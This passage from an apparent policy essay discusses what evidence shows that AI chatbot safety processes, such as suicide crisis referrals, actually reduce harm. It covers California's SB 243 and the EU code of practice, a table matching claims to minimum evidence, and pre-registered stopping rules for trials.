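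The example also counts every harm equally. A company comparing deaths with unwarranted police visits would have to decide how many visits are as bad as one death, and it should publish the answer. It should run a half rollout only where leaving the other half without the process for a year would be acceptable.

### What California and the EU require

Two of the best-known sets of rules for AI safety processes require rather different evidence. California's SB 243, enacted in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention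 how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, and describe their protocols.

The number of referrals is a process measure, as ambiguous as OpenAI's counts of child-safety reports. SB 243 also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, which should help with detection. But as enacted, it doesn't require them to find out whether anyone contacted the crisis service or came to less harm, so a company could comply fully even if its protocol prevented no suicide attempts. The state will also lack comparable figures from before the law took effect in January 2026, because operators weren't required to report them.

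The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate a model's risks rigorously, to explain before release why the remaining risks are acceptable, and to use safeguards that hold up when people try to defeat them. They also agree to monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

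The code comes much closer to requiring evidence of effect, because a company has to explain why it thinks its safeguards are good enough. Most of that evidence will still come from tests of the model and its safeguards, and the code does not require a comparison of real harm with and without a safeguard. Leaving this out makes sense for the four risks that every signatory must assess (loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), because catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. Companies could make one for a process that handles suicidal users, but suicide is not among the four risks.

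Companies can collect a lot of information without making this comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists sources for its risk assessments, including model evaluations, outside research, expert consultation, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents. Monitoring could show whether a safeguard reduces harm, but only if the company arranges a basis for comparison in advance.

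Regulators could ask for more evidence without demanding a trial from every operator. California could require large operators to report how many referred users contacted a crisis service, counted through dedicated links. It could also let them compare two versions of a crisis message, provided they publish the results.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

How much evidence to require depends on the claim. The table below sets out the minimum evidence that should support each of five claims. It is a synthesis of the evidence discussed so far, not an accepted standard.

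| Claim | Minimum evidence | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The process runs | Records of daily work, with a random sample of cases that an outsider has checked | A written protocol or a list of customers |
| It detects the right cases | Expert judgements of random samples of both flagged and unflagged cases, made without seeing the software's verdict, with rates for misses and false alarms; planted cases if the danger is very rare | The number of flags, or the miss rate alone |
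| It changes behaviour | A comparison with similar people or systems that did not get it, preferably by chance, using recorded actions | What people say they intend to do |
| It reduces net harm here | A randomised trial, or a strong comparison without random assignment, that measures the harm itself and includes people wrongly flagged or driven away | A better score on a surrogate measure that nobody has checked against harm |
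| It would do so elsewhere | Similar results in several independent settings, and reasons to think the new setting resembles them | One excellent trial |

Each claim needs its own evidence. Software could identify every suicidal user on a platform and still do no good if the response to each flag were useless.

Strong evidence for the later claims can sometimes make up for gaps in the evidence for earlier ones. If several good trials showed that an early-warning system cut hospital deaths, a hospital could sensibly use it without knowing exactly which patients it detects. For catastrophic harms, where the evidence in the fourth row can't be obtained, a developer can offer a safety case that outsiders have examined. The developer should claim only that the argument withstood their scrutiny, not that the process has reduced harm.

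An organization can sometimes adopt a process before it has the evidence in the fourth row. If the process is cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to hurt anyone, evidence that it runs and detects the right cases may be enough. A process that sends police to people's homes needs at least a credible plan for gathering the remaining evidence.

### Rules to fix before the results arrive

A company that adopts a process before it has good evidence should write down in advance what results would lead it to change or drop the process. Otherwise it can easily find something encouraging in the data. If a process has no effect and the company measures 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference at the 5% level is 64%. Naming one main outcome beforehand avoids this problem, and the other outcomes can still suggest ideas for the next study.

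Stopping rules matter for a similar reason. Suppose a company checks its results at five evenly spaced points during a trial and stops as soon as it sees a significant difference. If the process has no effect, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. With five checks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 instead of 0.05 brings the overall chance back to 5%. The company can set a lower bar for stopping because of harm, as long as it writes that rule down too.

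For a trial of phone calls from counsellors, the rules might read like this:

1. The main outcome is the number of suicide attempts in the six months after a user is first flagged.
2. A committee from outside the company checks for harm every month and can pause the calls.
3. The calls end after two years unless the results favour them or the company publishes its reasons for continuing.
4. The company publishes the results within six months of the end, whatever they are.

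The third rule requires those who want to keep a process to argue for it. Without an expiry date, a process introduced in an emergency tends to stay until a critic can prove that it fails, and the critic rarely has the data. Governments could write the same kind of rule into law by stating beforehand which finding would lead them to extend, narrow or repeal a duty.

AI companies have begun to call for criteria agreed in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to decide which monitoring improvements they need before crossing each capability threshold, according to Anews. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would be more useful if they covered user safeguards as well as model tests, and required evidence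 of what happened to people.

A company has little to gain from announcing that its crisis message did nothing, so it should list each trial in a public register before the trial starts. Outsiders can then see when results haven't been published. Null results are worth publishing even if they are embarrassing. The Dutch helpline trial's disappointing result, for example, could keep other services from relying on tailored messages that may not increase contact with a helpline.

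Independent researchers also need access to the data. Chatbot companies hold the records of which users were flagged, and hospitals and coroners hold the records of who was injured or died, so neither can measure alone whether escalation reduces harm. A trusted body could match the two sets of records, remove the names and let approved researchers analyse the result on its own computers. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms to study certain risks, but this covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service. Matching would still need a lawful basis, because people who confided in a chatbot during a crisis did not expect anyone to look up what happened to them afterwards.
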